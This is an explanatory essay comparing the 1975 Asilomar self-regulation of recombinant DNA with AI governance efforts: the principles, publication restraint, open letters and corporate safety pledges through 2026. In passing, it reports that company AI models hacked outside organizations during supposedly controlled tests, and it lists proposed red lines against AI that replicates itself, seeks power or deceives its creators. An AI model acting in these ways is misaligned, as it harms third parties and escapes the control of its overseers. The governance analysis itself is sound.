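# Should AI research be governed by Asilomar-style scientific self-regulation rather than binding law?

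## What was decided at Asilomar in 1975, and did it work?

Research can be governed by self-regulation, in which a profession or industry writes and applies its own rules without a legal duty to do so, or by binding law, which consists of statutes and regulations that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. The best-known case of self-regulation in science is the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, where molecular biologists met on the California coast and agreed on safety rules for their own work with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) met there in 2009 and 2017 with that example in mind, and people who argue about how to govern AI still cite the 1975 conference, some as a model and others as a warning.

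People often merge three questions in this debate: who writes the rules, who enforces them, and whether they cover research or the products that come out of it. But scientists can draft rules that a government agency enforces, and a legislature can regulate the sale of a product without regulating the research behind it. "Asilomar" has become shorthand for scientists both writing and enforcing the rules, though the events of the 1970s were more mixed.

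### From a shelved experiment to federal guidelines

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory about her next experiment. She planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in animals, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg to object that an escaped bacterium might spread a cancer gene through the population. Berg at first saw no real danger, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), but he suspended the work that winter. When Mertz found an easy way to make the hybrid molecule in 1972, she sterilized the product instead of putting it into bacteria.

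The technique spread anyway. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had spliced bacterial DNA and grown the result in living cells. Listeners saw at once that almost any two pieces of DNA could now be joined. With the participants' backing, the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences asking for a study of the hazards and published the letter in *Science*.

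The Academy turned to Berg, whose group of eight met for one day in April 1974. Some members felt that a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research, would infringe on scientists' right to design their own inquiries. Peterson (2010) points out in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that the closest precedent was a 1940 agreement among physicists to withhold nuclear results that might help Germany and its allies build a bomb. So the group kept its request narrow. That July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to defer experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. It asked only for caution with experiments that spliced random fragments of animal DNA into bacteria.

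Nobody in the United States had the power to enforce the letter, but one commercial supplier shipped the necessary enzymes with a printed notice that buyers must not use them for the experiments Berg's group had named. In Britain, the Medical Research Council, a public funder, turned the request into an effective ban.

The conference ran from February 24 to 27, 1975. Peterson counts 153 participants: 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. They argued for days without agreement. Berg later credited the breakthrough to a proposal to grade experiments by risk and match the precautions to the grade, which freed the participants from an all-or-nothing vote on the whole field. The lawyers also helped bring about agreement. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how courts could hold scientists liable for harm and how the Department of Labor could regulate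 laboratories as workplaces. In Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a narrative history of the episode, Berg recalls that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience." The organizers wrote their recommendations overnight. They were wary of a vote they might lose, but the British biologist Sydney Brenner, a fellow organizer, forced one, and the participants approved the recommendations by a wide margin.

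The organizers reported in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most work could resume under four levels of containment. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and keep food and cigarettes out of the room. At the highest, they needed air locks, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, and a shower at every exit. Brenner proposed biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed to defer some experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and work with more than 10 liters of culture where the product might be harmful. They expected to start with strict rules and relax them as knowledge grew.

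An advisory committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's biomedical research agency, then turned the statement into working guidelines. Many biologists thought its first full draft was laxer than what they had agreed at Asilomar. Forty-eight of them signed a protest, and the committee tightened the text that December. NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

### Who enforced the rules

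NIH had no legal authority to regulate anyone beyond its own staff and the holders of its grants and contracts. But it paid for most of the research in the field and made compliance a condition of funding, which bound nearly every academic laboratory. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* contrasts the conference with its fiftieth anniversary. The biologists of 1975 made one joint promise about their own conduct, which a funder could turn into rules. The participants of 2025 published 27 "entreaties", requests that bound none of their signatories and gave a regulator nothing comparable to ratify.

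Companies took no NIH grants, so the guidelines did not bind them, but they followed them anyway. In an interview in Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study that looks for lessons for AI, David Baltimore, one of the organizers, said that everyone in the industry obeyed every recommendation. Grace thinks firms complied because they faced social pressure, had strong incentives to do so, and had more money for safety than universities did. Firms also had a stronger reason, according to Peterson. Joseph Califano, the responsible cabinet secretary, had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the NIH guidelines, which a firm that hoped to sell insulin could hardly ignore. Compliance was not perfect even in universities, where NIH had the most leverage. Yi notes that a UCSF team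 broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

In the summer of 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build, and the city council halted recombinant DNA work for three months. The council appointed a review board of residents, which after months of study recommended controls stricter than NIH's. The council made them law in 1977. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the ordinance prohibited work at the highest containment level, required strict conformity with the NIH guidelines and set up a city biohazards committee. David Baltimore complained that it forbade research that NIH allowed.

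Cambridge's later experience suggests that scientists and firms don't always do better under their own rules. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge over neighboring towns that had no ordinance, partly to be near the universities and partly because the political fight there was over. It helped the city revise the law and accepted inspections and fees in exchange for a settled permit. The Genetics Institute, another start-up, first tried unregulated Somerville, where it met a crowd of 200 worried residents, and then also settled in Cambridge. By 2024, about ninety communities around Boston had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world. Scheffler also reports that in California, Genentech and Cetus chose their sites partly to avoid local regulation.

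Congress came close to passing a law. By 1978 its members had introduced 16 bills. One included fines of up to $50,000 and prison terms, and another would have created a licensing commission with a majority of nonscientists. Biologists lobbied against the bills, no accident occurred, and Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill. NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980.

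Scientists largely wrote the rules, but a federal funder, a drug regulator and a city council did much of the enforcement. The moratorium was the only period when scientists in the United States policed one another without outside help.

### Did it work?

Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. She asked how closely the 1975 effort resembled preparations for AI risk, whether it succeeded, and what else it might teach people facing a new technology. She used documents, published histories, and interviews with Berg, Baltimore, the geneticist George Church, and Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell. MIRI cautioned that nobody had independently checked her conclusions.

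The effort did well on its immediate aims. Grace found that all scientists observed the moratorium, even those who disagreed with it, although her evidence relies on the recollections of Berg, who organized it. The conference reached agreement, although its organizers had expected none. It also improved everyday laboratory safety when many chemists and others with no training in handling microbes were entering the field.

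The feared hazards, however, turned out to be almost nonexistent, though scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known that in 1975. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the model, because the rules were never tested against a real danger and their record can't show that they would have stopped one. Grace gives the example of a laboratory where organisms escape about once a month until better procedures halve the rate. If the organism causes a stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem, but if it can destroy civilization, they only delay the catastrophe by a month. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their designers believed.

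Grace thinks the scientists could have moved many experiments into stricter categories if the danger had looked greater, and they did defer a few outright. She leaves open whether they would have shut down a large part of their own field over a moderate, unproven risk, and her evidence on their motives gives grounds for doubt. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that colleagues judged their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted that he would probably have rationalized his worries away if his own work had been at stake. Many participants wanted above all to keep outside regulators away. That wish and the fear of lawsuits pushed them to write rules, but wanting to avoid regulation also gave them a reason to look more united than they were. When one working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organizers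 declined to publish its view at length beside their own.

Grace found that both cases involved a fairly new kind of threat, speculative reasoning, and little chance to learn safely from mistakes. She also found differences. AI risk was more novel, since people anticipated outcomes with no precedent, such as total unemployment or government by nonhumans. Eminent biologists led the effort in 1975, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments already under way, while most AI safety work looked fifteen years ahead or more. Her point about eminent scientists is out of date, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, have since become prominent in warning the public about its dangers.

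### What the organizers left out

At the opening session, Baltimore announced that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of humans or the use of the technique in weapons. Historians and scholars of science have criticized that decision ever since. Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who sat on the Cambridge review board, objected in his 1982 history that the participants had considered only the hazards of experiments they themselves wanted to do and ignored commercial ventures and deliberate misuse. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), said the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends." Some participants made a related complaint at the meeting, including Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, who told the scientists that weighing the risks of their experiments against the benefits was a social decision they were not competent to make.

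The omissions mattered. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons program, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Stanford had also applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Berg learned of it shortly before the conference and was horrified. Cobb argues that if the news had come out then, the public would have seen the whole exercise as a scheme to get rich.

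In *Taking responsibility*, an article in *Science*, the historian of biology J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) takes the criticism further. He grants that self-regulation may win scientists autonomy for a while but argues that in the long run it has bred "reactive distrust." The Boston record lends this some support. Years after experts had declared the technique safe, Cambridge firefighters answering an alarm at Biogen refused to enter the building because they feared what was inside. Berg believed instead that scientists earned a good deal of trust by warning about the risks of their own work and inviting the press. They could both be right about different audiences, but neither claim is based on measured public opinion.

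Berg and Baltimore answered the complaint about scope by telling Grace that the conference succeeded largely because they had confined it to scientific questions. Berg said the participants had no control over germ warfare, and a debate on the whole ethics of genetic medicine would have taken up all four days. They added that the format suits only scientific problems; an attempt to repeat it for stem cell research failed because that dispute was about values. This explains persuasively how 150 people reached agreement, but it is a weaker defense of the model. It implies that such a meeting can settle how to do an experiment safely but has little to offer on whether anyone should do it or who should profit. Disputes over AI often raise questions of the second kind.

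With so much left open, people remember the meeting in incompatible ways. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that Luis Campos, the historian who led the organization of the 2025 anniversary summit, described three of these memories in his welcome address. In one, Asilomar is a model of ethical self-government. In another, it was a needless disruption of good science, a view held by James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. In the third, an elite used the meeting to escape oversight. None of these fits the evidence neatly. The scientists did restrain their research, but the hazard they feared was not real. They did want to keep legislators out, but they accepted a federal agency's conditions to do so.

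### Which of the 1975 conditions hold for AI

The 1975 meeting alone is weak evidence for a general method. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the law professor Hank Greely defined the Asilomar process as a call by scientists for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues, and found too few examples to judge whether it works. We can still identify the circumstances that helped in 1975 and ask whether AI shares them.

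Only a handful of laboratories could do the work in 1975, and the virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that with such a "very tiny number of people" one could keep things more or less under control. AI research as a whole involves far more people. Only a few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but they are commercial rivals. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspected that competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary consensus like that of 1975 harder to reach today.

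One public funder, NIH, dominated recombinant DNA research. This is probably the most important condition that AI does not meet, because NIH's grants turned a statement by scientists into rules with consequences. Private investment and revenue pay for frontier AI, so a government that wants to attach safety conditions to the work has to use something other than research grants.

The hazards discussed at Asilomar were concrete and near. The gap between them and the hazards of AI has narrowed since Grace wrote. At the 2025 summit, biologists discussed the misuse of AI in their own field as a current problem, and they could describe it about as specifically as Berg's colleagues described a cancer gene in a gut bacterium. Fears that people may lose control of much more capable AI systems are still harder to connect to a particular experiment that someone could agree not to run.

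Finally, the biologists believed that legislators would act if they themselves did not. AI companies also face the threat of legislation, and the European Union has already passed a law. But the threat weakens as commercial interests grow. Berg thought people lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research once commercial products were in prospect. In 1975 those products were still years away, so the scientists could promise restraint before anyone had much to lose by it. Cobb, writing about AI fifty years later, thinks large financial interests are already involved and little can now be done to regulate it until the harm becomes overwhelming.

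## What have AI researchers' own attempts at self-regulation produced?

AI researchers first met at Asilomar in 2009, when far less money was at stake in their field than now and they would have given up little by promising restraint. They made no such promise because they saw little that needed restraining. Since then, researchers have tried shared principles, limits on what they publish, and public appeals, and have increasingly asked governments to regulate.

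### The AAAI panel, 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. He commissioned a study of where AI might lead and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members. After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of them met at Asilomar on February 21 and 22, 2009.

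The panel split into three subgroups. The first examined long-term fears, including loss of control over intelligent machines and an "intelligence explosion," in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The second examined nearer-term problems such as privacy, programs that can't explain their reasoning, and criminals who might build malware that learns. The third considered legal and ethical questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake and how people will respond to machines that imitate feelings.

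Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel's members were skeptical about both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. The members still wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and they wanted scientists to tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely. They proposed no rules. Their reassurance also failed to come across in The New York Times, which covered the study that July under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man."

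Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar mainly because it is a beautiful place to think, and partly for its association with the biologists' 1975 meeting. They shared the biologists' sense of social responsibility and hoped to write an equally crisp report, but they said the similarities ended there. The biologists had a powerful new technique and a moratorium to resolve, while AI researchers openly called the pace of their field disappointing.

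Opinion shifted within about five years. In *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action," partly because the warnings came from outside the field and sounded overhyped. By the time he wrote the slides, many researchers thought progress was accelerating. Computers had finally begun to see and hear, and companies were investing on a scale new to the field. But researchers had not agreed on how to respond, and Selman doubted that the biologists' 1975 approach of containing or banning dangerous experiments would help. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, because self-driving cars need autonomy too. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves.

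The panel's lasting product was an institution for further study. In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose standing committee recruits a panel to report every five years. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) includes loss of control in a list of 18 topics, though Horvitz still expected the harm from delaying useful AI to outweigh the dangers that some people feared. The recommendations of the study's panels are not binding.

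### The Asilomar AI Principles, 2017

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, brought a much larger group to Asilomar in January 2017. Horvitz and Selman helped organize the meeting. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), published for the institute, lists about 155 attendees, almost the same number as in 1975, but this group had much closer ties to commerce. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI and Demis Hassabis from DeepMind, and Elon Musk was both a participant and a sponsor. Sixteen journalists had watched the biologists' debates in 1975, whereas the institute released recordings of the 2017 meeting only for speakers who approved.

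Staff at the Future of Life Institute condensed existing reports on AI into a draft list of principles, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They surveyed the invitees before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording, added new principles and sometimes produced rival versions of the same one. A final survey measured support for every version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

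Such a high threshold favors statements that require little of anyone, and even then some signatories had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with a principle against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was close, an idea he believed distracted people from job losses and terrorism.

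The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The "race avoidance" principle calls for teams that develop AI to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Another principle calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves, and a third gives people the right to access and control the data they generate. The text does not define a strict measure or name anyone to judge whether a developer has taken one. The containment levels of 1975 were specific enough for NIH to turn into conditions for grants, which no funder could have done with "race avoidance."

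Thousands of people have signed the Asilomar AI Principles, including Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute's counts range from 3,542 signatories (1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others) to 5,720. Nobody monitors compliance, and signatories who ignore the principles face no penalty.

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher invited to the institute's 2015 conference but not to this one, refused to sign. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, Hibbard (2017) objected that people disagree about values, so a principle that AI should conform to "human values" settles little. The list also required explanations only when AI caused harm or took part in a court's decision. Without a general duty to disclose what advanced systems are for and how they work, he argued, the public would have to trust a technical elite to interpret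 the principles well.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticize the process as well as the text. In their view, the institute used the prestige of the 1975 conference to promote longtermism, the belief that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority, and to keep the public and regulators passive while industry stayed in charge. The 1975 biologists were publicly funded and kept to laboratory hazards they understood, whereas the 2017 group included people with a financial stake in AI and focused on speculative catastrophes when surveillance and discrimination by automated systems were already well documented. They also quote Berg, who warned in 2008 that this kind of effort would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

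Some of their facts are wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, when it was about 155, and they name Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the AI industry, among the people conspicuously absent, although Conn lists her as present. Their charge about present harms is also too strong, because the list covers privacy, personal data and the use of AI in court. But the lower attendance helps their main argument, because it means an even smaller invited group drafted principles in the name of all humanity.

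The usual reply is that principles shape later policy, and Blue and Hogan accept that the Asilomar AI Principles set the agenda for later frameworks. California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018. In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), Future of Life Institute staff called the vote historic but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations." In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), the institute presented them to the United Nations as one of the earliest tools of AI governance.

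The principles influenced other documents, but their effect on conduct is much harder to find. In an open letter of March 2023, the institute itself cited the principle that people should plan for advanced AI with commensurate care, complained that this was not happening, and warned of a "dangerous race" to build ever larger models. Research leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed race avoidance six years earlier.

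### Deciding what to publish, 2019–2026

A laboratory can also restrain itself on its own, by withholding work it considers dangerous. OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it chose a staged release, publishing smaller versions first to watch for misuse. It released the smallest version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), in November. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

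In August 2019, before OpenAI took the last step, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own replica of its largest model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's restraint therefore delayed public access to such a model by roughly six months. The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the caution worked or was unnecessary, and Grace found the same difficulty with the recombinant DNA rules.

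The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by several large technology companies in 2016, has tried to establish shared practices for publishing research and releasing models. Its 2021 recommendations on responsible publication called for researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, and for conferences and journals to consider those harms in peer review. In its 2023 guidance on deploying models, it advised developers of frontier AI to begin with staged release and restricted access before considering making a model openly available. Both documents are voluntary. Conferences could enforce the 2021 advice by rejecting papers, but a company can announce a model on its own website without going through peer review.

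The most serious case so far came on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

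The case for silence is stronger here than it was for GPT-2. The danger is specific, and delay gives everyone time to move to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. But GPT-2 was replicated, and a third company could probably repeat this discovery too, since two made it separately. Both warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

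Secrecy also makes the findings harder to check. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which set out attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone could verify the HAWK result by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing it recover the keys. The AES result was harder to verify, since experts must confirm that even a machine-checked proof proves the right statement. Outside researchers can't make either kind of check on the December findings and have to rely on the two companies and the US government.

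Unlike the biologists of 1974, who stopped their experiments and published their reasons, Anthropic and OpenAI have continued their research and withheld the results. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is plausible for cryptography, where defenders need to know about a weakness before attackers find it. It also means that the companies restrict publication and access, but not what they investigate.

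### From appeals to colleagues to appeals for law

The open letter of March 2023 was AI's nearest equivalent to the 1974 moratorium. In it, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory paused and no government forced one to.

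Most of the people who signed the 2023 letter were asking somebody else to stop, whereas Berg's group had asked colleagues to put off experiments that its own members might otherwise have done. Blue and Hogan put the chance of a real pause at "slim to none," because it conflicted with the companies' pursuit of profit. They also report that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors thought the letter exaggerated what the systems could do and so drew attention away from the responsibility of the companies that built them.

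Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and Altman, who by then headed OpenAI. The statement contains no specific request to governments, which helps explain why the head of a leading company and scientists who wanted to restrain such companies could both sign it.

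The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have been more specific. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first in October 2023. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), it was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks and inform talks between governments. In Beijing in 2024, participants proposed red lines, including a ban on developing systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators.

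At Venice that September the group turned to enforcement. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, they put the burden of proof on developers, who "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross such lines. They also suggested that countries could deny market access to those that break global standards. In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai and urged international cooperation on misalignment, the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

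The latest statement came from a meeting at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University published the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (Tsinghua AIR, 2026). The signatories expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Horvitz and Selman's panel had foreseen malware that learns, but knew of no case of it in 2009. The London group wants governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. It wants these thresholds written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone." For biology, it proposes tiers of oversight modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. This resembles Asilomar's graded containment of 1975, except that public authorities would get early access to the riskiest systems, so developers would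 not be the only ones evaluating them.

IDAIS participants can only advise governments, and have no more power over them than the 2017 conference had over companies. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 researchers and other staff from more than ten firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a similar appeal in a public statement (吕, 2026, *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai). They warned that leading companies may be close to automating AI research and that, under competitive pressure, no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

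ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that by September even Altman and Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, agreed that AI development needs to slow down. The 2017 participants had asked developers to solve this problem by cooperating. If rivals who agree that they should slow down still can't do it alone, restating the principle is unlikely to help. In October, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for strong regulation and a global oversight body, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

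The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2017 principles, now wants legislation too. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement, lists signatories including a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and evangelical leaders, a much broader group than the invitees of 2017. In February 2026 Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute, said that people's safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write red lines into law. One of the 23 principles had stated only that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided." In September 2026 the institute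 co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called on states to start negotiating a legally binding agreement on those weapons.

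## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Long before most of today's corporate pledges existed, critics of AI ethics doubted that companies would keep promises that no one could enforce. They warned of "ethics washing", the use of ethical principles to look responsible and fend off regulation.

### The ethics-washing argument

Ben Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, argued that companies and governments had begun to talk about ethics where they would once have talked about law. An ethical code is easier to adopt and shape than a statute, and a company can choose from many codes one that fits what it already does. Wagner proposed signs of a serious effort, such as outside participation, independent oversight and a clear account of how the commitments relate to existing law.

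Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, argued that vague principles would fail even among well-meaning developers. AI ethics had borrowed its approach from medicine, but doctors share a common aim in the patient's health, have long-standing professional norms and tested ways of applying them, and can lose their licenses. AI developers had no equivalent. They could all endorse "fairness" because the word hid their disagreements about what it required. Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues (2020), in *AI Ethics Should Not Remain Toothless*, added that people were treating ethics as a softer kind of law. Principles written like legal duties but without sanctions can't replace law, and companies can easily exploit them.

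If this argument is right, we would expect companies to keep the easy promises, interpret the vague ones in their own favor, and revise the demanding ones when they become a burden. We would also expect them to cite all of these promises throughout as a reason not to legislate.

Elettra Bietti (2020) agreed in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that companies abuse ethical language, but denied that this makes ethics useless. She argued that people need moral reasoning to work out what a law should require, and that anyone who accuses a company of ethics washing relies on it too. Her argument leaves open the possibility that legislators could later build on a weak pledge, though it doesn't make companies any more likely to keep their word.

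### What the companies promised

The Biden administration announced the first major set of pledges in July 2023. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien list the seven original signatories as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The eight commitments included testing models internally and externally before release, sharing information about risks, helping users recognize AI-generated content, and reporting publicly on what their models can and can't do.

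Some of the commitments were fairly concrete. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), the companies agreed to give only staff who need it access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to run a program to detect insider threats. But the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company that built no such model had promised very little.

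At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI and France's Mistral, went further. Each promised to publish, by February 2025, a safety framework explaining which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also agreed to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that point, even though holding back a model could make a company lose its place in the market.

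The latest American pledge came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google admitted that their models had hacked outside organizations during what were supposed to be controlled tests, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The 2023 commitments had centered on testing before release, but this harm occurred during the testing itself. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the new pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026).

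The accord runs to fewer than 400 words. The signatories promised strong internal controls, internal teams to oversee them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. Elon Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework." Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it contains no penalty.

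In December the companies agreed on dates with a federal task force. By December 31, each is to set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date before its audit is finished.

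The Dumfries House Principles, published on December 4, 2026, after a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland, are closer in spirit to the Asilomar AI Principles. The ten principles include making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and treating prudence at the frontier as common sense. It isn't clear who has agreed to them. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the announcement by the charity that ran the discussions, describes people from these companies only as contributors and says the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system.

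### How outsiders have scored them

The most direct test of the 2023 pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025), which turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each of the 16 companies on public evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Companies scored lowest by far on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero.

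A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may have good security that it doesn't want to describe to potential thieves. A high score can also reflect skill at publishing documents. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges, which companies made in public with no obligation to show how they were meeting them. Two years later, outsiders still couldn't tell whether a company had broken its security promise or kept it without saying so.

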